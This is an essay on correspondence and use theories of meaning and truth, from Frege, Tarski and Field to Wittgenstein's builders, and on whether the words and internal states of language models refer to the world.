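# Correspondence and use theories of meaning and truth, and whether language models refer to the world

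## What it means for words to refer and for sentences to be true

A theory of meaning is an account of how marks and sounds come to be about things, and a theory of truth is an account of what it takes for a statement to be true. One tradition holds that words mean by standing for things and that a statement is true when it agrees with the facts. Another holds that words get their meaning from how people use them, and that people learn and use the word "true" without comparing sentences with reality. This disagreement is much older than computers, but it now applies to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. When a model produces the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether "Paris" refers to the city or the program has only turned one string of signs into another.

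### The ants and the text message

Putnam (1981), in *Brains in a vat*, imagined an ant crawling on sand and leaving, by pure chance, a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, because it had never seen him and did not intend to depict him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a similar example with writing. At a picnic, ants wander through the sand and their tracks happen to look like the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class.

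Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel, not the earlier mathematician Giuseppe Peano, proved that arithmetic is incomplete. But Luke can only be wrong because he has said something about Peano in particular. The ants are not wrong about anything, because they haven't said anything. Someone at the picnic can read their tracks as a sentence, much as a soothsayer can read an eagle's flight as an omen, but the reader supplies the meaning.

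*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about. Luke's word "Peano" has this relation to Peano, and the tracks do not. Names are the usual examples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) also counts concepts, mental maps and pictures among the things that can refer. We can therefore ask whether a machine's inner workings refer, as well as the words it prints.

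What a word refers to affects whether sentences containing it are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates this with a pair of sentences. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but the same sentence with "John McCain" in place of "Barack Obama" is false. Only the name has changed, so the names must account for the difference, and the obvious explanation is that "Barack Obama" refers to the man who held the office and "John McCain" does not. Verb phrases can be treated similarly. "Is a Democrat" combines with a name to make something true or false, so one can treat its reference as a function that returns "true" for any object that is a member of the Democratic Party and "false" for any that is not.

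*Meaning* includes more than reference, since two words can refer to the same things and still differ in meaning. The encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who called animals with hearts "cordates" and animals with kidneys "renates". If every animal with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, the two words apply to exactly the same animals. But "all cordates are cordates" is trivial, while "all cordates are renates" is a zoological claim, and someone could easily believe the first and have no opinion on the second.

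Considerations like these lead many philosophers to posit *propositions*. A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a person believes or doubts. If John believes three false things about Indiana, those three things are propositions. Luke's message and a good Italian translation of it would express the same proposition. On this view, a sentence is *true* when it expresses a true proposition. The proposition that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic is true if and only if Peano proved it. Hardly anyone disputes this last claim. A correspondence theorist, who holds that truth is agreement with how things are, thinks it points to a relation between language and the world that still needs explaining. A deflationist thinks such statements, one for each proposition or sentence, already contain everything there is to say about truth.

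### What the word refers to and what the speaker refers to

So far "Luke refers to Peano" and "Luke's word refers to Peano" have meant the same thing, but a speaker and their word can refer to different things. Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) describes two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. In their language "Jones" names Jones and never names Smith, but Kripke thought there is clearly some sense in which both of them have referred to Smith. *Word reference* (Kripke's "semantic reference") is what the word refers to as produced on that occasion, here Jones, and *speaker reference* is what the person refers to by using it, here Smith.

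Kripke was extending the philosopher Paul Grice's general distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. Jeff Speaks's lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* retell Kripke's example, in which a burglar tells his partner, "The cops are around the corner." The words mean that the police are around the corner, but the burglar may well mean that it is time to run.

Speaker reference and word reference make different demands on whatever produces a word. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, sets out Kripke's conditions for speaker reference. The speaker must wish to talk about a particular object, believe that the word refers to it, and produce the word while asserting something or performing some other speech act. Something without wishes or beliefs cannot meet these conditions. Word reference does not appear to require them,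 since Kripke holds that the conventions of the language, together with various facts about the world, determine what a word refers to. This is why Mandelkern and Linzen consider only the words. They ask whether "Peano" refers to Peano when a model produces it, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anyone.

Bianchi doubts that there are two kinds of reference. If I mean to email one colleague and the message goes to another, my attempt has failed, and nobody concludes that the first colleague received an email "in another sense". Bianchi sees no reason to treat the leaf-raking conversation differently. Kripke's own advice supports him, since the same 1977 paper calls it the lazy man's approach to philosophy to posit an ambiguity whenever a theory runs into trouble. Bianchi may be right about the verb "refer", but we still need to ask separately what a name names and whom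 its user has in mind, and this distinction is the one that matters for language models.

A harder question is whether words refer because speakers use them to refer, or whether speakers can use them to refer because the words already do. Followers of Grice give the first answer and hope to explain word reference in terms of what speakers intend. If they are right, every word that refers depends on someone's intentions, but not necessarily on those of whoever is producing the word now. For example, strangers may use a person's name eighty years after a parent chose it.

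### Truth, meaning and the case of the machine

What truth is, what gives words their meaning, and whether a language model's words or internal states have that meaning are three separate questions. Answering one does not automatically answer the others.

David Lewis distinguished describing a language, as a system that pairs symbols with aspects of the world, from describing the psychological and social facts that make it the language of a given population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with an anthropologist studying table manners, who can record which actions a community treats as rude and can also ask what makes this set of rules, and no other, the etiquette of that community. Similarly, we can record that the name "Peano" refers to Peano, and then explain that it does so because of how people have used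 it.

Once meaning and reference are distinguished, a use theory of meaning can allow that words refer. P. F. Strawson, a philosopher at Oxford, held both views in his account of phrases such as "the table". On his account, such a phrase is meaningful as long as it is clear what people can use it to do. It refers when someone uses it in the right kind of situation, one in which there is a suitable table to talk about. The encyclopedia's entry on reference traces the more general idea that referring is fundamentally something people do with words back at least to Susan Stebbing and the later Wittgenstein. Even the theory that a name refers to whatever someone first gave it to, which seems the most opposed to a use theory, relies on a chain of uses linking that first occasion to the present.

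The disagreement is often about which uses of a word matter and how much they explain. The philosopher Paul Horwich, for instance, explains the meaning of "dog" by regularities in people's acceptance of sentences containing the word. He suggests that people who know little about dogs may still mean dog by "dog" if they are disposed to defer to experts and their own use is close enough to the experts' use. Speaks (2019), in *Notes to Theories of Meaning*, replies that someone who dislikes experts and refuses to defer to them surely still means dog by "dog". Horwich and Speaks could both accept that the word refers to dogs.

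Views of truth can be combined just as freely with views of how language gets its meaning. A deflationist about the word "true" can still think that names refer through their history, and a correspondence theorist can think that only human practice could have attached sentences to the facts they must agree with to be true.

Agreement about how human words refer also does not settle whether a language model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen are externalists about reference, meaning that they think facts outside a speaker's head, such as a word's history, help to fix what the word refers to. They note that Butlin, also arguing from externalism, concluded in 2021 that the words of chatbots refer but those of plain language models do not. A use theorist must likewise decide whether what a model does with "Paris" is the right sort of use.

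### What a language model is

To see why chatbots and plain language models might differ, one needs to know a little about how engineers build them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetical units in layers, with a number called a *weight* on each connection between them. Text goes in as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in that vocabulary the network computes

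P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability that it comes next, given the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should score highest. To write a text, the system picks a probable token, adds it to the end, and runs the whole computation again on the longer sequence.

Everything between a language model's input tokens and its output probabilities is numerical. The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers, a *vector*, which is the same wherever that token occurs. Then, layer by layer, a mechanism called *attention* mixes into each vector some information from the others, giving more weight to those that matter in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". Linguists also call this link between two words reference. The dispute is about whether anything connects the word "class"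 to an actual class, with a room and a teacher. The vectors and other numerical activity inside the network are called the model's *internal states*.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions on text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In *post-training*, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it on examples of prompts with good responses, and then using people's rankings of its answers to favour helpful and honest ones. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check.

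Many current systems receive more than text. Software converts a photograph into vectors, which the network processes along with the vectors for words. Developers also connect models to tools. The model produces a search query or a short program, other software runs it, and the results become further input. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower taken this morning connects Paris to the network by a much shorter causal path than an old guidebook does. A sceptic will answer that the photograph, too, arrives as numbers. Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on what one thinks reference requires.

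### "It only predicts the next token"

The fact that engineers trained a language model to predict tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all it does, or that it therefore cannot refer to anything. Millière and Buckner call the step from the training to "all it does" the *redescription fallacy*, and they find two mistakes in it. It overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting the next token of ordinary text. It also treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does, although a network may meet that objective in many ways, some of which involve a good deal of internal work. Models that learned only to predict text have turned out to be able to translate and to solve mathematical problems.

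Subject-verb agreement is a small, well-controlled example. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. A network could sometimes get this right by luck or shallow habit. But in a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural from the internal activity of BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT's verb agreement got worse, so it had been keeping track of number and using it. Saying that BERT fills in missing words is true but leaves this out, and saying that a chatbot predicts the next token may leave out as much.

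Avoiding the fallacy does not show that any model refers. Grammatical number is a feature of sentences, so a network can track it without any connection to actual keys or cabinets. Millière and Buckner also accept that training data and architecture limit what a model can learn, and they warn that a model may pass a test for the wrong reasons, for example because the answers were in its training text. Their methodological point is that we find out what a trained model does by examining it.

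We can ask whether the words a language model produces refer, and also whether its internal states are about anything outside it. The answers could differ. The word "Paris" printed by a ticket machine plausibly refers to the city, though hardly anyone would say the machine has an internal state about Paris. Conversely, a network might contain a usable map of French cities in its vectors but report it in a code that no community has ever used, so its output would not refer to anything by anyone's conventions.

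## Correspondence theories of meaning and truth

Correspondence theorists usually begin with Aristotle, who wrote that a person speaks truly in saying of what is that it is, or of what is not that it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* calls this a muted version of the theory, because it doesn't specify what in the world makes a particular statement true. Later writers made the relation more explicit. Philoponus, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, located truth in the agreement between things and statements, rather than in either alone, and compared this agreement to the fit between a shoe and a foot. Thomas Aquinas called truth the equation of thing and intellect.

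This view of truth goes naturally with a view of meaning in which names stand for things, predicates such as "sleeps" and "loves" stand for properties and relations, and a sentence combines names and predicates to describe how things are.

### Facts and pictures

Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore made facts central to the correspondence theory. They had previously held that a true proposition is a fact, which leaves nothing for it to correspond to. That view also implies that a false proposition is something in the world that resembles a fact but isn't one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, around 1910 they came to doubt that there could be such things, gave up propositions and turned to correspondence. Russell wrote in 1912 that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact", and it is false when there is none. If I believe that my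 keys are in the kitchen but they are in the car, we can explain why my belief is false by saying that no fact corresponds to it, without supposing that a false proposition exists in the world.

Facts must be more than collections of things. Ann's loving Bob and Bob's loving Ann involve the same two people and the same relation, but either could be the case without the other. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) explains how a sentence can capture this difference. On his account, a sentence is a picture of a possible situation. Its elements are names that stand for objects, and the arrangement of the names shows how the objects are arranged.

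A driver might explain a collision by placing toy vehicles on a table. One toy stands for her car and another for the lorry, and their positions show where the vehicles were on the road. If she places them wrongly, they still show a collision, but one that never happened. A sentence can likewise be meaningful but false. Its meaning depends on what its elements stand for and how they are arranged, while its truth also depends on how things are in the world.

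The driver has no toy for "not" or "or". Wittgenstein said his fundamental idea was that such words do not stand for anything, and Russell agreed that we shouldn't look for an object in the world called "or". On their theory, *logical atomism*, only the simplest sentences correspond to facts, and rules determine whether every sentence built from them is true or false. "Bob sleeps or Bob loves Ann" can be true just because Bob sleeps, so the world need not contain an either-or fact.

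Logical atomists had trouble saying which sentences are the simplest. The toy stands for the lorry because the driver has decided that it does, but they left open what makes a name stand for an object. Wittgenstein later looked for an answer in how words are used.

### Frege on sense and reference

In an influential account of how names contribute to sentences, the German logician Gottlob Frege had already distinguished a name's reference, the thing it refers to, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but the first presents it as a light seen before sunrise and the second as a light seen after sunset. Because the senses differ, astronomers had to discover that the two names refer to the same planet. Sense determines reference, so two expressions with the same sense cannot refer to different things.

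Frege extended the distinction to whole sentences. The sense of a sentence is the thought it expresses, and its reference is its *truth value*, which is either truth or falsity. If we replace a name in an ordinary sentence with another name for the same thing, the thought may change but the truth value stays the same.

Frege was not a correspondence theorist, although correspondence theorists often use his work to explain sentences. He held to the end of his life that truth is too basic to define (Asay, 2013, *Tarski and Primitivism About Truth*).

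### A language with two names

In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published a method for defining truth exactly. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) wrote that he wanted to do justice to Aristotle's formula, which he found clearer than later talk of truth as agreement with reality. He required a definition of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, an equivalence like this one: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

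His method is easiest to see in a very small language. It has two names, "Ann" and "Bob", and two predicates, "sleeps" and "loves". We first list what each word denotes, or, in the case of a predicate, what it applies to:

- "Ann" denotes Ann, and "Bob" denotes Bob.
- "Sleeps" applies to a thing if and only if that thing sleeps.
- "Loves" applies to two things, taken in order, if and only if the first loves the second.

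Then we give a clause for each way of building a sentence. Here N and M can be either name, and S and T can be any sentences of the language:

- "N sleeps" is true if and only if "sleeps" applies to what N denotes.
- "N loves M" is true if and only if "loves" applies to what N denotes and what M denotes, in that order.
- "not S" is true if and only if S is not true.
- "S and T" is true if and only if S is true and T is true.

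Now suppose that Bob is asleep and Ann is awake, and that Ann loves Bob but Bob does not love Ann. Take the sentence "Ann loves Bob and not (Bob loves Ann and Bob sleeps)", where the brackets show how much the "not" covers. We can work out its truth value from the inside outwards:

1. "Ann loves Bob" is true, because "Ann" denotes Ann, "Bob" denotes Bob, and she loves him.
2. "Bob loves Ann" is not true, because he does not love her.
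3. "Bob sleeps" is true.
4. "Bob loves Ann and Bob sleeps" is not true, because "Bob loves Ann" is not true.
5. "not (Bob loves Ann and Bob sleeps)" is therefore true.
6. The whole sentence joins two true sentences with "and", so it is true.

The sentence's truth depends both on what its words denote and on how things are with Ann and Bob. If Bob had loved Ann, the sentence would have been false, even with no change in the language. It would also have been false if "Ann" had denoted Bob and "Bob" had denoted Ann, though the two people were just as they are.

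The clauses also yield the equivalences that Tarski required. "Ann loves Bob" is true if and only if "loves" applies to what "Ann" denotes and what "Bob" denotes, in that order. The names denote Ann and Bob, according to the list, and "loves" applies to Ann and Bob in that order if and only if Ann loves Bob. Hence "Ann loves Bob" is true if and only if Ann loves Bob. The four clauses yield an equivalence like this for each of infinitely many sentences, since one can keep adding "not" and "and".

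Words like "everyone" need one more device. "Everyone loves Bob" has the form "for all x, x loves Bob", and "x loves Bob" is neither true nor false, because "x" does not name anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*, this is why Tarski first defined a more general relation, *satisfaction*, and then obtained truth from it. Ann satisfies "x loves Bob" if it is true when "x" stands for her. "For all x, x loves Bob" is true if everything the language is about satisfies "x loves Bob". Here that includes Bob, so he must love himself.

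Tarski's definition of truth for a language has to be given in another, richer language, as we have just used English to define truth for the Ann-and-Bob language. This avoids a contradiction. A language that can call its own sentences true allows someone to write "This sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not. Tarski thought that we could define truth exactly only for languages with an exactly specified structure, and only approximately for languages like English or Polish. In English, for example, we cannot work out whether "Bob believes that Ann sleeps" is true from whether "Ann sleeps" is true.

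### Field's complaint

The calculation started from a list on which "Ann" denotes Ann, and Tarski's method does not explain why the name denotes her. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, made this the basis of a well-known criticism. Field thought Tarski had achieved something important by explaining the truth of whole sentences by what their simplest parts denote. Tarski also thought he had explained denotation itself, but Field argued that he had only listed what each name denotes. For English names of countries, Tarski's account amounts to the claim that a name denotes an object if the object is France and the name is "France", or the object is Germany and the name is "Germany", and so on through all the names.

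To show what is wrong with this, Field compares denotation with valence, the number chemists use to represent how an element combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence by a list, with +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur and so on. Every entry would have been correct, but the list would not have explained why potassium has +1. Early in the twentieth century, scientists explained valence by the structure of atoms. Field thinks denotation needs the same sort of explanation. If lists were good enough, he says, one could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch with her victims.

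The list has other shortcomings that an explanation would not have. It goes out of date when speakers introduce a new name. German names need a separate list, so "denotes" would mean one thing for English and another for German. And a list of what names actually denote doesn't help us work out what would follow if people had used "Germany" for France.

In an older explanation that Field attributes to Russell, a speaker links "Cicero" to a description, such as "the denouncer of Catiline". The words in the description depend on more basic words, until we reach some that the speaker connects directly to things by being acquainted with those things. Field found this very implausible. For one thing, it would make "If Cicero existed, he denounced Catiline" true by the rules of language, though historians might discover that it is false. He had more hope for the then-new causal theories, which explain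 denotation partly by causal links between Cicero and our uses of his name, but he did not claim that anyone had a complete theory.

Field's demand comes from *physicalism*, the doctrine that physical facts can in principle explain all other facts, including facts about what words denote. Field may have held Tarski to a stricter physicalism than Tarski had in mind. Donald Davidson rejected the demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded reference as a theoretical construct that needs no explanation, causal or otherwise.

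But when we ask about machines, we face something like Field's demand whether or not we are physicalists. We could write a list for the ants' tracks at the picnic, pairing the marks "Peano" with Peano, and then use Tarski's clauses to calculate that the tracks are false, even though they are neither true nor false. The same list is correct for Luke's text message. To decide whether it is correct for a language model's output, we need to know what makes it correct for Luke and incorrect for the ants. A follower of Davidson doesn't have to explain this name by name, but still has to explain why Luke's whole sentence is true or false and the tracks are neither.

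### Reasons to hold the theory

Defenders of the correspondence theory have often just said that it is obvious. Descartes wrote that he had never had any doubts about truth, and took the word to mean the conformity of thought with its object. In a 2009 survey of regular faculty at 99 leading philosophy departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence and 24.8% favoured deflationism. But the theory may seem obvious only because people hear it as a platitude, since "that corresponds to the facts" is an ordinary way of saying "that's true".

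A better argument is that what is true does not depend on what anyone believes. Ann may love Bob without anyone, including Ann, realising it. A mistaken belief can also fit with everything else a person believes. This is a problem for the *coherence theory*, which says that a belief is true when it fits into a system of beliefs. If one person's system includes "Ann loves Bob" and another's includes "Ann does not love Bob", both beliefs would seem to be true on this theory.

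This is a good argument against the coherence theory, but it doesn't favour correspondence over every rival. A deflationist can also say that "Ann loves Bob" is true if and only if Ann loves Bob, regardless of anyone's opinion.

The argument from error gives more support to reference. In Plato's dialogues, certain sophists argue that nobody can judge falsely, because to judge falsely is to judge what is not, and what is not isn't there to be judged. Plato answered that the parts of a sentence do different jobs. In "Theaetetus sits", the name picks out Theaetetus and the verb ascribes sitting to him. If he is standing, the sentence is false, but it is still about him. Luke's mistake has the same structure, since the name has to pick out Peano whether or not the rest of the sentence is true of him.

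Truth also seems to explain success. Suppose Ann wants to see Bob, believes that he is in the library, and goes there. She will find him only if her belief is true. In general, people who act on true beliefs about how to get what they want tend to get it, and a correspondence theorist can explain why: their beliefs match the world in which they act. A deflationist will reply that Ann succeeds because Bob is in the library, and that we use the word "true" only to make the same point about many people at once. I think this reply works for the single case, but it doesn't explain why Ann's belief about the library is connected with Bob in a way that leads her to him.

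Field gives a similar example of learning from other people. A friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow there. We would have thought this very unlikely, but he can recognize snow and has no reason to lie. So we conclude that what he said is probably true, and we infer from this that there was snow in Alabama. Field suspects that people first developed the notion of truth for inferences like this one.

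The inference works because the friend's reports depend on the weather. But a barometer's readings also depend on the weather, and we can learn about the weather from them without thinking that the barometer has said anything. So the fact that people learn about Paris from a chatbot does not show that its word "Paris" refers to Paris.

### Comparing sentences with reality

Probably the most influential objection to the correspondence theory is that nobody could tell whether a sentence corresponds to reality. *Truth, correspondence theory of* (Rasmussen, 2018) puts it this way: if truth requires correspondence, you cannot know whether any proposition is true. All our access to the world comes through perception and thought, so we can compare one belief with another, but we cannot compare a belief with the world as it is before anyone has thought about it.

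The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this objection confuses what truth is with how we find out what is true. People knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and someone who knows the chemistry can still identify water by tasting it. Similarly, even if truth is correspondence, someone can know that Bob is asleep without knowing anything about correspondence. It seems to be enough that they look at him with good eyesight and come to believe, correctly, that he is asleep. The coherence theory doesn't make truth any easier to check, since nobody can check a belief against all of their other beliefs.

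A related objection is that Field wants to attach language to reality from outside our theories, when we can only ever work within them, like the philosopher Otto Neurath's sailors, who must repair their ship at sea. Field replies that he is not trying to step outside our theories. He expects psychology and neurophysiology, which are parts of our theory of the world, to help explain denotation. If that theory has no room for a connection between words and things but we go on talking about one, Field says, then our conceptual scheme "breaks down from the inside".

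I find these replies convincing, and they apply to machines as well. A sentence can be true even if nobody has checked it and its writer had no way to. This also holds for a language model's sentences, which people sometimes say can't be true because the model cannot check them against reality. The question at this stage is whether the model's words are connected to anything.

### Are facts only shadows of sentences?

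P. F. Strawson and W. V. Quine suspected that philosophers had invented facts to suit the correspondence theory. We can't pick out the fact that Ann loves Bob except with the sentence "Ann loves Bob" or something very like it. Quine wrote that facts are "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence". More complicated truths add to the suspicion. It is true that there are no hobbits, as Rasmussen observes, but it's hard to see what in the world this could correspond to. Russell accepted negative facts to deal with such cases, but many philosophers have found them hard to believe in.

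Davidson argued that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one. Suppose a sentence corresponds to the fact that Ann loves Bob. The phrase "the thing that is Diogenes, and Ann loves Bob" picks out Diogenes if Ann loves Bob and nothing if she does not. Saying that this thing is Diogenes is logically equivalent to saying that Ann loves Bob, so Davidson takes the two to state the same fact. But since snow is white, "the thing that is Diogenes, and snow is white" also picks out Diogenes, so we can substitute this phrase for the first without changing the fact. The result is logically equivalent to "snow is white". The original sentence therefore corresponds to the fact that snow is white and, by the same steps, to every other fact.

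Critics reject both kinds of step, arguing that logically equivalent sentences may state different facts and that long descriptions like these do not behave like names. A correspondence theorist can also avoid the dispute by doing without facts. The Ann-and-Bob language needed only Ann, Bob, who sleeps, and who loves whom. "Not (Bob loves Ann)" was true because "Bob loves Ann" was not, and no negative fact was needed. The objection therefore does more damage to Russell's version than to one in Tarski's style, which uses denotation and satisfaction instead of facts.

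### Mathematics and ethics

The correspondence theory seems most natural for sentences about people and cities. "Torture is wrong" also seems true, but many philosophers doubt that the world contains moral facts or a property of wrongness. These philosophers can say that moral sentences express feelings or commands and are neither true nor false, that they are all false, or that they describe social facts. Another option is to accept moral facts.

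Another option is that truth takes different forms in different subjects. But we often combine subjects in a single argument. "Anyone who breaks a promise acts wrongly, and Bob broke a promise, so Bob acted wrongly" is a good argument with one moral premise and one ordinary one. If the premises are true in different senses, it isn't clear in what sense the conclusion must be true. Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch reply that truth is a single property that different subjects realise in different ways, much as one job can be done by different means. They then have to say which way applies to a sentence that mixes subjects, such as "immoral acts happen in space and time".

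Mathematics fits Tarski's clauses well. "7 is prime" is true if and only if "is prime" applies to what "7" denotes. But numbers don't cause anything, so a causal theory cannot explain why "7" denotes 7. Field's demand for an explanation of denotation is therefore hardest to meet in mathematics, and equally hard for mathematicians and machines. This makes "Paris" a better test case than "7" for whether language models lack some connection to the world that people have.

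### What a model's sentences would need

On this theory, a model's sentence can be true or false only if its names denote things, its predicates apply to things, and something makes this so. If "Paris" and "Germany" in a model's output denote the city and the country, then "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false. If they denote nothing, the sentence is neither true nor false, like the ants' tracks. A high rate of correct answers cannot show that the words denote, because counting the answers as correct already assumes that they do.

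The theory does not by itself require the model to have beliefs, but it may require something similar, depending on where denotation comes from. Field says that a particular use of a name denotes an object if the person who spoke or wrote it was referring to that object, which makes word reference depend on speaker reference. Applied strictly, this would mean that a model's "Paris" denotes the city only if the model refers to the city, or if we can count some person as having produced the word. If the conventions of English are enough, as Kripke's account of word reference suggests, the model may not need to refer to anything, but it must produce English words and not just marks that look like them.

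Field ties denotation to particular uses because the same words can be about different things. One person says "John takes grass" to report that John Smith smokes marijuana, and another to report that John Jones steals lawn material. Language models take account of context in a somewhat similar way. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle 2024), which assesses models by the theories of Frege and Russell, points out that a model represents "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model might well distinguish John Smith from John Jones in the same way. Doing so would be useful, and perhaps necessary, for its uses of "John" to denote the right man. But this would not be enough, since a reader can also distinguish two characters in a novel, neither of whom exists. For a use of "John" to denote John Smith, something would have to connect that use with him.

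## Use theories of meaning and truth

Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* left open how names get attached to objects. He later came to think that this question rested on too simple a picture of what words do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, he turned from formal logic to ordinary language in the 1930s and 1940s, and developed most of the ideas for his second book, *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in seminars at Cambridge. In its preface, he admitted to "grave mistakes" in the *Tractatus*. Defenders of use theories usually start from the *Investigations*.

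Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* opens with a passage from Augustine's *Confessions*, in which Augustine says that as a child he learned what objects were called by watching adults name an object and turn towards it. Wittgenstein finds in this a picture of language in which words name objects and sentences are combinations of names. This picture leads easily to the idea that every word has a meaning, which is the object the word stands for. He thinks anyone who describes learning this way has in mind words like "table" and "bread" and people's names, and assumes that other kinds of word need no special attention.

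In Wittgenstein's first example, someone hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" in a table of colour samples, and recites the numbers up to five, taking out one apple of the right colour for each number. He does something different with each word. Some mathematicians would say that "five" stands for an object, the number 5. The shopkeeper doesn't need to know this, and someone who knew only this would not know how to serve the customer.

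### The builders

Next Wittgenstein describes a language that Augustine's account does fit. A builder, A, works with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and an assistant, B, passes them in the order A needs. Their language has four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A calls one out and B brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call.

Suppose B learned "slab" from a teacher who pointed at slabs and said the word, so that he now pictures a slab whenever he hears it. B has learned the language if he fetches a slab every time A calls "Slab!", even if he pictures nothing, but not if he just stands there picturing one. The picture may help him, but the purpose of the call is to get slabs to A. If the teacher had followed the same pointing with different training, such as in stepping out of the way of whatever A called, B would have understood the word quite differently. Wittgenstein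 compares this to a lever that works a brake, which is a brake lever only because of the rest of the mechanism and on its own "may be anything, or nothing".

So far the description covers what A and B do and how B learned to do it. We can add that "slab" is a name and that it signifies slabs, which is true and sometimes useful. A new assistant who knows that the words are calls for stones, but brings blocks when he hears "slab", needs to be told this. An assistant who doesn't know what the calls are for would learn nothing from it about fetching. The statement that "slab" signifies slabs is an abbreviation that works for people who already know the rest of the use.

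Wittgenstein then adds more kinds of word: letters that serve as numerals, "this" and "there", which are used with pointing, and some colour samples. A can now say "d, slab, there" while showing a sample, and B goes to the pile, recites the letters up to "d", takes a slab of that colour for each letter, and carries them to the place A points to. One can say that "d" signifies a number just as "slab" signifies a kind of stone, but this doesn't make B's uses of the two words any more alike. Similarly, we would learn little about rulers from being told that all tools modify something, the hammer modifying the position of the nail and the ruler our knowledge of a thing's length.

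A correspondence theorist can accept most of this, since Tarski's clauses already treat "not" differently from "Ann". The disagreement is about the order of explanation. On Augustine's picture, a word is first attached to a thing, and this explains how we can use the word. Wittgenstein agrees that naming is like attaching a label, but asks what the label is for. He says that naming a thing is not yet a move in the language-game, just as putting a piece on its square is not yet a move in chess.

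Wittgenstein calls words and the actions that go with them, taken together, a *language-game*. The stones are part of the builders' game, so "use" covers much more than which words follow which. He says we could imagine this game as the whole language of a tribe, but Rush Rhees, a friend who co-edited the book, doubted that such a small game amounts to a language. If people had only these four calls and never used them away from the building site, Rhees thought, they would be exchanging signals, and there would be no conversation for the calls to belong to.

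### Pointing at two nuts

Wittgenstein argues that a learner can misunderstand a definition given by pointing, however carefully the teacher points. Suppose a teacher points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." Wittgenstein calls this definition perfectly exact, yet the learner may still take "two" to be the name of this particular pair of nuts. If the teacher wants to name the pair, the learner may take the name to mean a number. Even when we introduce a person by name, a listener could in principle take the name to mean a colour or a point of the compass.

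The teacher can say "This *number* is called 'two'", which works if the learner knows the word "number". If he doesn't, somebody has to explain that word too, and explanations in words have to end somewhere. Pointing works well for people who already know what kind of word they are learning. "That is called 'sepia'" helps someone who knows that sepia is a colour, and "This is the king" helps someone who knows how to play chess but has never seen pieces of this shape. On this diagnosis, Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country already speaking a language and only needed the local words.

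Whether a teacher is pointing to a piece of paper's colour, shape or number depends on what the teacher and learner were doing before and what would count as getting it right afterwards. Saying that the learner just has to guess what the teacher is pointing to doesn't explain what makes it the colour rather than the shape. The finger may not move between pointing to one and pointing to the other. The teacher may attend to the colour, but people do this in many ways, such as covering the outline with a hand or trying to remember where they have seen the colour before, and a learner could watch all of this and still go wrong. How the learner took the definition shows in how he goes on to use the word.

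The child's mind still contributes something. The psychologist Ellen Markman has proposed that young children tend to take a new word as applying to a whole object, which would rule out many wrong guesses. This fits Wittgenstein's view. He imagines someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist. Teaching by pointing would not work with such a person, because it depends on reactions that most people share and that nobody had to explain to them.

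### Meaning and use

Wittgenstein argues that a name's meaning is not the thing it stands for, because the name can keep its meaning after the thing ceases to exist. When Mr N. N. dies, the bearer of the name dies, but the name must still have a meaning for "Mr N. N. is dead" to make sense. Wittgenstein gives a similar example with the builders, in which A calls for a tool named "N" without knowing that it has broken. B may not know what to do. But they could also have a convention that B shakes his head when A calls for a broken tool, and then "N" would have a place in their game even though there was no longer a tool for it to name.

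Frege could agree with this, because he had already separated a name's sense from its reference. Wittgenstein instead looks at what people do with the name. His statement that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language" has become the slogan of use theories.

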